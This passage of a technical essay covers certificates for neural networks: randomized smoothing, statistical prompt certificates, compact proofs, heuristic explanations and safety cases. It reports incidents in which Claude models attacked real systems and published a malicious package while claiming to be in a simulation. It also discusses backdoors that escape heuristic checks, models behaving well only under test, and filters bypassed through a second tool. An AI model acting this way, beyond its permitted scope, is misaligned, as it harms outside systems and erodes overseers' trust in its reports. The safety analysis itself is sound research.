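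Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues run the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of the input and use a lower confidence limit on p, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. That chance comes only from the random noise used to estimate p. If the estimate is sound, the certificate covers every change within the radius, including one chosen by an attacker.

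On ImageNet, they certified correct labels for 49% of test images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3, taking 110 seconds per image. Accuracy without any attack fell from 67% at the smaller radius to 44% at the larger one, because larger radii need more noise. Even when the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the method cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ.

*LipNeXt* (2026), whose Lipschitz certificates involve no sampling, argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates rules out smoothing for security-critical uses. Smoothing takes thousands of runs per image, which is a serious drawback, but its error rate is easier to reduce than this argument implies. When the network gives all the noisy copies the same label, cutting the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many copies for the same radius. A more basic limitation, already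 noted for denoised smoothing, is that the certificate does not cover the original network.

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They added noise to the image, left the text prompt unchanged and used a second model to judge whether each response was harmful. Using 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds and gave about half the radius obtained with 10,000 copies.

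Their correction for the second model's mistakes assumes that it errs equally often on harmful and harmless responses. Suppose instead that it labels 40% of harmful responses as harmless and makes no mistakes on harmless ones. If 70% of the responses are harmful, it will label 58% of all responses as harmless, and the certificate will wrongly identify harmless responses as the majority. Seferis and colleagues leave noise on text prompts as an open problem, since words have no direct equivalent of normally distributed noise.

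### What zero failures proves

Most statistical certificates for language models sample prompts instead. An engineer chooses a distribution of prompts, draws some of them independently, counts the acceptable responses and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of an acceptable response. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), from Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois, describes this procedure and uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid for any sample size. Lumos itself is a programming language for defining the prompt distributions.

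The most favourable result is a test with no failures. If the model fails on a fraction q of the distribution, the chance of seeing no failure in n prompts is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn).

If a network fails on a fraction q of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent random prompts is about e^(-qn), which falls to 5% when qn is about 3. So if we test n prompts and see no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The exact limit is 5.8% for 50 prompts and about 1% for 300. Getting the limit down to one in a billion would take about three billion prompts.

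The result covers only the distribution that supplied the prompts. Suppose the failing prompts have a total probability of one in a billion. A test of a million prompts will almost certainly find none, but someone who knows one of the failing prompts can send it every time. The bound extends to distributions that make no prompt more than r times as likely as before, where the failure rate is at most 3r/n, but an attacker need not keep to any such r. The earlier dual certificates for distribution classes avoid this problem by proving something about all the inputs between the samples.

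### Certificates for conversations and prompts

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (2025), Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, from the same group, sampled whole conversations. For each harmful goal, they drew 50 sequences of related questions from a distribution, and GPT-4o judged whether any response revealed the dangerous information. The method needs no access to the weights, so they could test closed models.

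In the cybercrime scenarios, the median interval for Amazon's Nova Premier was 0–7.1% under two of the four distributions, which is the two-sided interval for zero failures in 50. For Claude Sonnet 4, the median interval was 2.8–20.5% when the questions came in random order, sometimes with added jailbreak text, and 19.5–46.7% when each question depended on whether the model had refused the previous one. The model was the same in both tests, so neither interval describes its risk in general. The intervals also don't account for any mistakes by GPT-4o.

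Sampling whole conversations avoids combining single-turn certificates into a guarantee that weakens with each turn. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 99%, multiplying these probabilities guarantees only 60.5% for 50 turns and 36.6% for 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) reduces this decay by grouping the states of a conversation and modelling how its safety margin changes. That improvement depends on this model of the conversation being right, while sampling complete conversations needs no such model.

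Wadhwa and colleagues combined sampling with BEAVER's exact bounds for single prompts. They randomly drew 300 adversarial prompts per task and called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved the model unsafe on it, using the same 90% threshold as before. For each of five models, at least 42% of the prompt distribution for the privacy task was risky, at 95% confidence.

These results provide better evidence of danger than of safety. In the earlier toxicity test of Qwen3-4B, 54 of the 300 prompts were risky and 104 undecided. Wadhwa and colleagues count undecided prompts as not risky, which gives a lower limit of 14% on the risky share. Counting them as risky gives an upper limit of about 58%. More samples would reduce the statistical error, but most of this range comes from the undecided prompts.

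Another approach lets the model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested this and obtained certificates for only 7–11% of 716 configurations. The certificates were reliable, with one violation among 261 to 409 certified cases, depending on the statistical bound. The main obstacle was the models' high error rates. On one question-answering task with an error rate of 80%, no configuration was certified even when the permitted risk was 20%.

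Chaudhary and colleagues consider black-box statistical certificates the strongest possible guarantees for deployed systems. This claim is reasonable for closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot see, but too strong for open ones, since BEAVER gives exact bounds for individual prompts.

### Compact proofs

A compact proof uses an understanding of how a network works to avoid checking every input. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to output the largest of k numbers, then proved lower bounds on its accuracy.

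ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains the trade-off between a proof's length and its bound. A brute-force proof runs the network on every input and gives the exact accuracy. If each input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) runs. A trivial proof requires no runs but shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Proofs between these extremes use the network's structure.

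In this task, the transformer can succeed by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying the number it attends to. A proof can check these two steps separately, on small combinations of numbers instead of whole sequences. The length of the "cubic proof" grows roughly with the cube of the number of possible values, which is only 262,144 for 64 values.

But other parts of the network also affect the output, and a proof has to assume that they all push in the wrong direction at once. Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points, and 100 unexplained interactions can each change this lead by up to 0.1. Together they could reduce the lead by 10, so the proof fails. If their signs were random and independent, the total change would typically be about 1, which is too small to change the answer.

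The relaxation gap has a similar cause. In experiments by Gross and colleagues, shorter proofs gave looser bounds. ARC expects the problem to be much worse in large networks and considers provable guarantees for them unworkable as a long-term goal.

Even a good compact proof of accuracy is weaker than a worst-case certificate. If it shows that the network is right on at least 95% of inputs, the remaining 5% could include every input that matters for safety.

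### Heuristic explanations

ARC argues against proof because a lack of structure is hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although there is no known reason to expect anything else. ARC proposes to assume a lack of structure by default and to revise the estimate when someone points out a pattern. It calls the resulting argument a heuristic explanation.

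For the 100 interactions above, such an explanation would treat the signs as independent until someone found a connection between them. Gabriel Wu, then a visiting researcher at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower limits were. The comparison favours the heuristic method, because a proved limit cannot exceed the true accuracy, while an estimate may fall on either side of it.

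ARC compares explanations using surprise accounting, which adds the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once we accept it. In ARC's example, a logic circuit with eight inputs always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

| What the explanation notes | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
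|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR removes more than half of the surprise that the circuit always outputs TRUE. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, and the last gate outputs TRUE if either half does. Only the full explanation is also a proof, since the one before it would still predict FALSE for about 22% of inputs.

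### What could go wrong with default assumptions

The earlier backdoor shows the danger of assuming there is no structure. Its trigger is an n-bit key that scrambles to a fixed 2n-bit string. A heuristic explanation that treats the scrambled string as random would estimate the chance of a match at 2⁻²ⁿ for a random input, while the true chance is about 2⁻ⁿ. Both chances are tiny, but the supplier knows the key and can trigger the backdoor at will.

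ARC proposes building the explanation while the network is training, so that the explanation can account for how a backdoor got into it. This could help a developer who controls the training, but not a buyer who receives only the finished weights.

Researchers who have worked on the programme see another obstacle in facts that a network learned from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text did, and nothing inside the network explains why. An explanation has to include some such regularities as brute facts. But if it also includes "the model behaves well when asked" as a brute fact, it will not reveal a model that behaves well only during tests. ARC has no settled rule for deciding which regularities can be treated as brute facts. No formal language for heuristic arguments is yet general enough for large networks.

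### Estimating rare outputs

One intended use of heuristic explanations is to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in a test. Importance sampling, an existing method, does this by making the rare output more likely and then correcting for the change. Suppose a failure needs three unlikely tokens in the prompt, each with a probability of 0.001, so the failure has a probability of one in a billion. If we sample each token with a probability of 0.1 instead, one prompt in a thousand fails. Counting each failure as a millionth of a failure gives the right average.

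The estimate is reliable only if the altered distribution reaches all the important failures. If another kind of failure needs three different tokens, the method may never sample it, in which case the estimate will be too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism in general terms of work by Wu and ARC's Jacob Hilton, and of several related methods, because their estimates have no guarantees of accuracy.

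Nazeri and colleagues avoid the problem by computing only a lower limit on the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. They steer the search towards harmful responses using a direction in the model's activations, then add up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the distinct harmful responses found. Apart from any mistakes by the classifier that judges harm, the total is a valid lower limit however poor the search was. It can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. Ordinary sampling often gives a lower limit of zero here. In one of their examples, a model produced no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1, where its choice of tokens is more random.

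ARC hopes to estimate such probabilities from a network's internal structure, without first finding a failure. The estimate would have to be extremely precise. An error of 0.001 hardly matters when estimating an accuracy of 95%, but it would hide a failure rate of one in a billion.

### How the methods compare

The table lists the largest models in the studies above and in the competition results for dual certificates.

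| Evidence | What it assumes | What it concludes | What others can check | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual certificate | The equations match the running network | No violation anywhere in the input set | The multipliers, without repeating the search | VGG16, 138 million parameters, selected properties |
| Randomised smoothing | Independent noise and, for generated text, a reliable judge | The majority vote is stable within a radius, with high confidence | The calculation, or a repeat with new noise | LLaVA 1.6, changes to the image only |
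| Prompt-distribution certificate | Independent prompts and a reliable judge | A limit on the failure rate for one distribution | The count, or a repeat with new prompts | Closed commercial models; 70 billion parameters with exact bounds per prompt |
| Compact proof | The equations match the running network | A lower limit on average accuracy | Every step of the proof | A small transformer that finds the largest number |
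| Heuristic explanation | No important structure beyond what the explanation includes | A best estimate, open to revision | The calculation, but not the absence of other structure | The same small transformer |

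## What a certificate can support in a safety case

An engineer with a valid certificate still has to persuade someone else, usually a regulator, that the system is safe to use. The certificate proves an inequality about a function, and safety-critical industries use a safety case to connect that inequality to the regulator's decision about harm to people.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It contains claims, evidence such as test results or proofs, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Engineers often draw these as a flow chart in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in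 1965.

It is easy to leave out the arguments that connect evidence to claims in a safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The same mistake is easy to make with a certificate. Because it is a proof, people may assume it proves whatever claim it is used to support.

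*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. In its six steps, developers describe the whole system and its setting, list the unacceptable outcomes, justify their assumptions about the setting, divide the system into subsystems, assess the risk from each subsystem, and assess the risk from interactions between them. A certificate is evidence about one subsystem, for use in the fifth step. Its relevance depends on the outcomes listed in the second step and the assumptions justified in the third.

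Clymer and colleagues list formal certification among their "trustworthiness" arguments, which are arguments that a system reliably behaves as intended even though it could cause harm. Such arguments can be undermined by a "black swan", an input rare enough to be missed in testing but common enough to occur in use. A certificate rules out black swans across the whole input set X, which testing cannot do. If the certified network is a monitor that restrains another model, the certificate instead supports a "control" argument, which is an argument that the system cannot cause the harm while certain restrictions are in place.

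### Four premises

Suppose the claim is that a network f never causes a certain harm. A certificate supports this claim only together with three other premises:

| Premise | What it states | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Whenever the network's response to x causes the harm, g(x) > 0 | Hazard analysis, knowledge of the task |
| Inputs | Every input in use lies in X | Sensor limits, operating rules, access controls |
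| Certificate | The maximum of g over X is at most 0 | The multipliers and a checker |
| Match | The running system computes the certified f | Tests of the final build, bounds on rounding error |

If the harm occurred, the first premise would imply that some input had g(x) > 0, the second would place that input in X, and the fourth would make it an input to the certified network. The third premise rules out such an input.

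Duality settles only the third premise. A solver computes the multipliers from the weights, the set X and the formula for g, none of which contains information about what happens after the network produces its output. If an engineer writes the wrong formula, the multipliers for it can still pass every check.

When a certificate covers a class of distributions, the second premise is that the real input distribution belongs to that class. The conclusion is then an upper bound on the probability of harm.

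Safety cases can also attach probabilities to their claims. Suppose the premise about the specification has at most a 3% chance of being false, the one about the inputs 2%, the one about the certificate 0.1% and the one about the match 1%. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 6.1%. A perfect checker would lower this to 6%. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. If a premise is false, the certificate no longer rules out a catastrophe, though one may not follow. Other evidence would therefore have to rule one out for most of that 6%.

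The input premise can also fail for only some inputs. If a fraction q of inputs falls outside X by chance, the harm rate is at most q. This limit doesn't hold against an attacker, who can choose inputs outside X every time. An engineer can add a check that switches to a backup system when an input falls outside X. The safety case then depends on the check working and the backup being safe.

The match premise should be rechecked whenever the software changes. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes a machine-readable record that links each safety claim to a cryptographic hash of the model file and to the test conditions. Retraining changes the hash, so the old claim does not automatically carry over to the retrained model. The hash identifies only the model file, so it does not show that the surrounding program prepares the inputs correctly.

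Claims about several components must be combined as carefully as they are proved. Zhao suggests the minimum of two models' robustness scores as a conservative score for the pair when they vote, but this is not a guaranteed lower bound if a disagreement counts as a failure. For example, models with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would get a combined score of 0.6. If the first fails on 20% of inputs and the second on a different 40%, the pair succeeds on only 40%.

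### A small physical system

The ACAS Xu networks are well suited to certificates because they have few inputs, all of them physical quantities. Researchers trained them to replace a lookup table of about two gigabytes that contained advice for aircraft in danger of colliding. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The inputs to each network are the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft.

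In the property from the first section, the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Each network gives every advisory a score and chooses the one with the lowest. Writing C for "clear of conflict", we have

g(x) = the smallest of fⱼ(x) − f_C(x) over the other four advisories j,

which is positive exactly when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The smallest of four numbers is never more than a weighted average of them, so

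g(x) ≤ Σ wⱼ(fⱼ(x) − f_C(x))

for any non-negative weights that add up to 1. These weights are four more multipliers. If "strong left" scores lower than "clear of conflict" throughout one case of a branch-and-bound proof, for instance, a weight of 1 on "strong left" is enough for that case.

The certificate premise is well supported for ACAS Xu. In the competition, the best verifier settled every ACAS Xu benchmark problem with a proof or a counterexample, and independent checkers can confirm many of the proofs. Given a counterexample, the engineer can retrain the network, override it near the counterexample, or drop the requirement if it turns out not to matter for safety.

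The other premises take more work to establish. In the benchmark, X for this property contains distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. Two aircraft flying towards each other at these speeds close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cross the 300-foot band in about 0.15 seconds. The system updates its advice about once a second. An encounter could therefore pass through the whole certified region between two updates, and the certificate would never apply to it. A safety case would need certificates for many more regions, covering the entire approach.

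The harm to prevent is a collision, but g concerns only a single advisory. A network that always answered "strong left" would satisfy this property, even when turning left led to a collision. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, an engineer has to combine the network with equations for how both aircraft move and assumptions about how quickly the advised aircraft responds and what the intruder does.

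The second premise is manageable when the inputs are physical measurements. If the distance sensor can be off by 50 feet, true distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet can produce readings from 1,450 to 1,850 feet, so X has to include that wider range. Checking whether a reading lies in X takes only a few comparisons. To support the match premise, the engineer has to show that the program scales the five measurements correctly and selects the right network from the 45, and that rounding errors cannot cancel the margin.

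Aviation standards already treat a proof as one part of a safety case. The main software standard, DO-178C, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, that allows proofs to replace some tests. Applicants must justify that the method is sound, state and justify the assumptions behind each analysis, and still test the software on its target hardware. But DO-178C relies on engineers tracing each piece of code to a requirement, which they can't do for the individual weights of a network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning therefore adds objectives for data and training. It also calls for applicants to define the system's operating conditions, which provide the information needed for the input premise.

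The 2023 standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust. It can help an assessor judge whether a developer produced a certificate properly. The developer still has to show that the chosen robustness property is relevant to the harm in question.

### Choosing a score for a language-model agent

Suppose a language model can run commands on a computer, and the harm is an attack on somebody else's system. Certificates cannot yet cover a deployed model of this kind, but even if they could, someone would still have to choose g.

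The simplest choice is a linear function of the model's logits, the numbers that determine the next token. For example, g could be the logit of a forbidden token minus the logit of a refusal token. Bound propagation can use such a score directly. A negative bound does not make the forbidden token impossible, though, because the model samples its output. If the forbidden logit is always at least m below the other, its probability at the usual sampling temperature of 1 is at most

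1/(1 + eᵐ).

The limit is 0.67% for m = 5 and falls to one in a billion at about m = 20.7. The score also covers only one token at one position. An attack can begin with a different word, and many attack commands consist of tokens that are harmless in other contexts.

A learned harm classifier can read the whole response and recognise harm in different wordings. The certificate would then prove that the classifier flags no response the model gives on X. A classifier that misses 1% of harmful responses in tests does not limit the rate of harm to 1%, because the model might always produce the kind of response that the classifier misses. Using the classifier's score in certified training could make this more likely, since training can lower g either by making responses harmless or by leading the model to give harmful responses that the classifier misses.

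The third option is a limit on tool calls, such as no more than ten emails or no connections to addresses outside an approved list. This score has an exact definition, and ordinary software can enforce the limit, for example by blocking the eleventh email, so the network needs no certificate. But one of the ten permitted emails could contain the customer database, and an approved address could belong to a service that forwards commands elsewhere.

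An engineer can combine these scores, for example by requiring both an approved address and a favourable classifier result before permitting a call. The classifier's errors still matter for every permitted call. Neither logits nor tool-call limits fully capture the harm, and a learned classifier brings back the problem of trusting an unverified network.

### Agents connected to the wrong network

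Four security incidents that Anthropic described in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* show how the input premise can fail. Claude models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and in seven runs they broke into or attacked real systems.

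In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

Someone could have certified the model for this exercise using an X that contained only responses from simulated computers and a g that allowed attacks on them. Even if the certificate was valid, its conclusion would not have applied once a real computer responded. The specification would also have failed, because the same command is acceptable against a simulated computer and harmful against a real one. Text alone may not show which kind of computer the model is attacking.

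The text did contain clues here. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool response from the incident without its context, the copies were much more likely to read it as evidence of a real system. An independent check on the inputs might therefore have detected the problem. The model in the incident kept stating that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and it regretted relying on what they said they believed.

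If X included the real internet, the input premise would be true, but the certificate would be impossible because no sound method can certify a model that violates the specification. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence that the environment was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

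According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in another exercise. The model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers knew it had internet access, so the problem was its behaviour rather than a wrong assumption about the network.

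The September assessment also illustrates the weakness of a learned g. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably. Anthropic believes that isolating the exercise from the internet would probably have prevented all four incidents, whatever actions the models attempted.

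### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to make all these assumptions formal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model. In many versions, the AI proposes an action with a proof, and a simple gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is correct.

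The gatekeeper checks each proposed action, so the AI that produced it does not have to be verified. That AI can be any size and need not be trustworthy. As with a dual certificate, the difficult search happens outside the part that people have to trust.

The world model can support a safety proof without predicting everything. For example, if it guarantees only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, that is enough to prove that a material with a melting point of 60 degrees will not melt. Supporters call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes every outcome that can happen and possibly some that cannot. It plays the same role as the convex relaxation of a network, and it can likewise be too loose to prove the desired property.

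The proof also doesn't have to cover a long future if the system has a simple backup controller that engineers already trust. Before each step by the advanced AI, the verifier proves only that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the proof fails, the backup takes over. Supporters see good uses for this in electrical grids and supply chains, where the relevant science is well developed, but some don't expect it to produce safe chatbots.

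In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem. Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into studying the threats directly. The objection concerns the specification and input premises, which a better verifier cannot settle. Supporters answer that every safety argument makes assumptions about the world, and that writing them down lets other people check them. This is an advantage only if somebody does check them. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, every prompt included the false assumption that there was no internet access.

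Hatfield-Dodds gives DNA synthesis as an example. Proving that a sequence is safe for humans would require far more biology than anyone knows. Supporters reply that a synthesis machine could accept only sequences on a list that experts have approved. A gatekeeper can check exactly whether a sequence is on the list, so the proof no longer depends on the unknown biology. Experts still have to judge which sequences are harmful, and a useful new sequence has to wait for their approval.

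Another dispute is about how strong the guarantees must be. Some critics say that engineers can estimate how likely a physical system is to fail but never prove that failure is impossible. In an online reply, Agustin_Martinez_Suñe points out that the specification can include probabilities, so the approach doesn't promise a failure rate of zero. For instance, a proof could show that the failure rate is below one in a million if the world model is right. The critics' concern then applies to the world model's probabilities, which usually have to come from data.

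Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people will keep powerful AI behind a gatekeeper. A program that only answers questions becomes an agent as soon as someone puts it in a loop that carries out its answers. A proof about the gatekeeper does not prevent someone else from running the same model without a gatekeeper.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body, has supported work on the programme. In early 2025, supporters acknowledged that there was no compelling demonstration yet, but they expected AI to make formal proofs much easier to write. This has happened in mathematics, where proof assistants now check AI-generated proofs that run to millions of lines. Such progress mostly helps with the verifier. No published guarantee of this kind appears to cover a frontier model acting in an open environment, where the world model and the specification are harder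 to produce than the verifier. The case for the programme is strongest for systems that people designed and already understand well, such as a power grid with known limits.

### What frontier safety cases rest on now

Developers of the most capable models currently rely on tests, monitoring and judgement. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The support for the claim about misalignment includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of the actual training, and an alignment assessment. The report also claims that its list of threats is sufficient, which serves the same purpose as the specification premise.

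Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent evaluator. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

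A safety argument based on limited capabilities stops being valid as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

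Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that others could confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Anyone can check the claim in a certificate, but that claim may have little to do with the risk.

Feakins and colleagues criticise frontier safety cases for a different reason. They argue that developers build a model first and then call it safe because tests found no serious problem. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one step in that process. By this standard, a certificate computed for a finished network is also evidence that comes too late. Certified training fits the engineering approach better, because the developer must choose a specification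 before training begins.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety authorities have already considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases. Whatever the document is called, someone should look for ways the specification, input and match premises could fail, because a certificate checker does not test them.

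### Claims that a certificate could carry now

The best candidates are small networks with a narrow task, such as controllers. Suppose a network keeps the level in a tank close to a target. Let x be the deviation from the target, u(x) the network's correction and w a disturbance, so that the next deviation is

x + u(x) + w.

A certificate might prove that x + u(x) lies between −0.8 and 0.8 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. If disturbances never exceed 0.1 in either direction, the next deviation lies between −0.9 and 0.9. This is inside the certified range, so the certificate also applies at every later step. If disturbances can reach 0.3, the deviation could leave the certified range after one step, so the safety case needs separate evidence for the limit on disturbances.

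Small monitors are another candidate. A monitor can read a larger model's internal activations and raise an alarm when its score is at least zero. Suppose a linear monitor has weights w with ‖w‖ = 2 and gives a recorded harmful case a score of 3. The alarm is then guaranteed for every change to that case's activations of length up to 1.5. For a small ReLU monitor, a dual certificate can prove the same kind of claim, with g equal to minus the monitor's score.

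This claim is most useful when engineers can limit how much the activations change. Suppose they compress a list of 4,096 activations, with an error of at most 0.01 in each. The total change has length at most √4,096 × 0.01 = 0.64, which is less than 1.5, so compression cannot silence the alarm on that case. An attacker who rewrites the prompt may change the activations by much more than 1.5, and nobody can yet compute a useful limit on how much such a rewrite changes the activations of a large model.

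For a text filter, the claim could be that a blocked message stays blocked if any one word is replaced with a listed synonym. Existing methods can attempt to prove this for small transformers, one message at a time. The safety case also requires that all outgoing messages pass through the filter. If the agent can send the same text through a second tool that bypasses the filter, the certificate remains valid but the harm can still occur.
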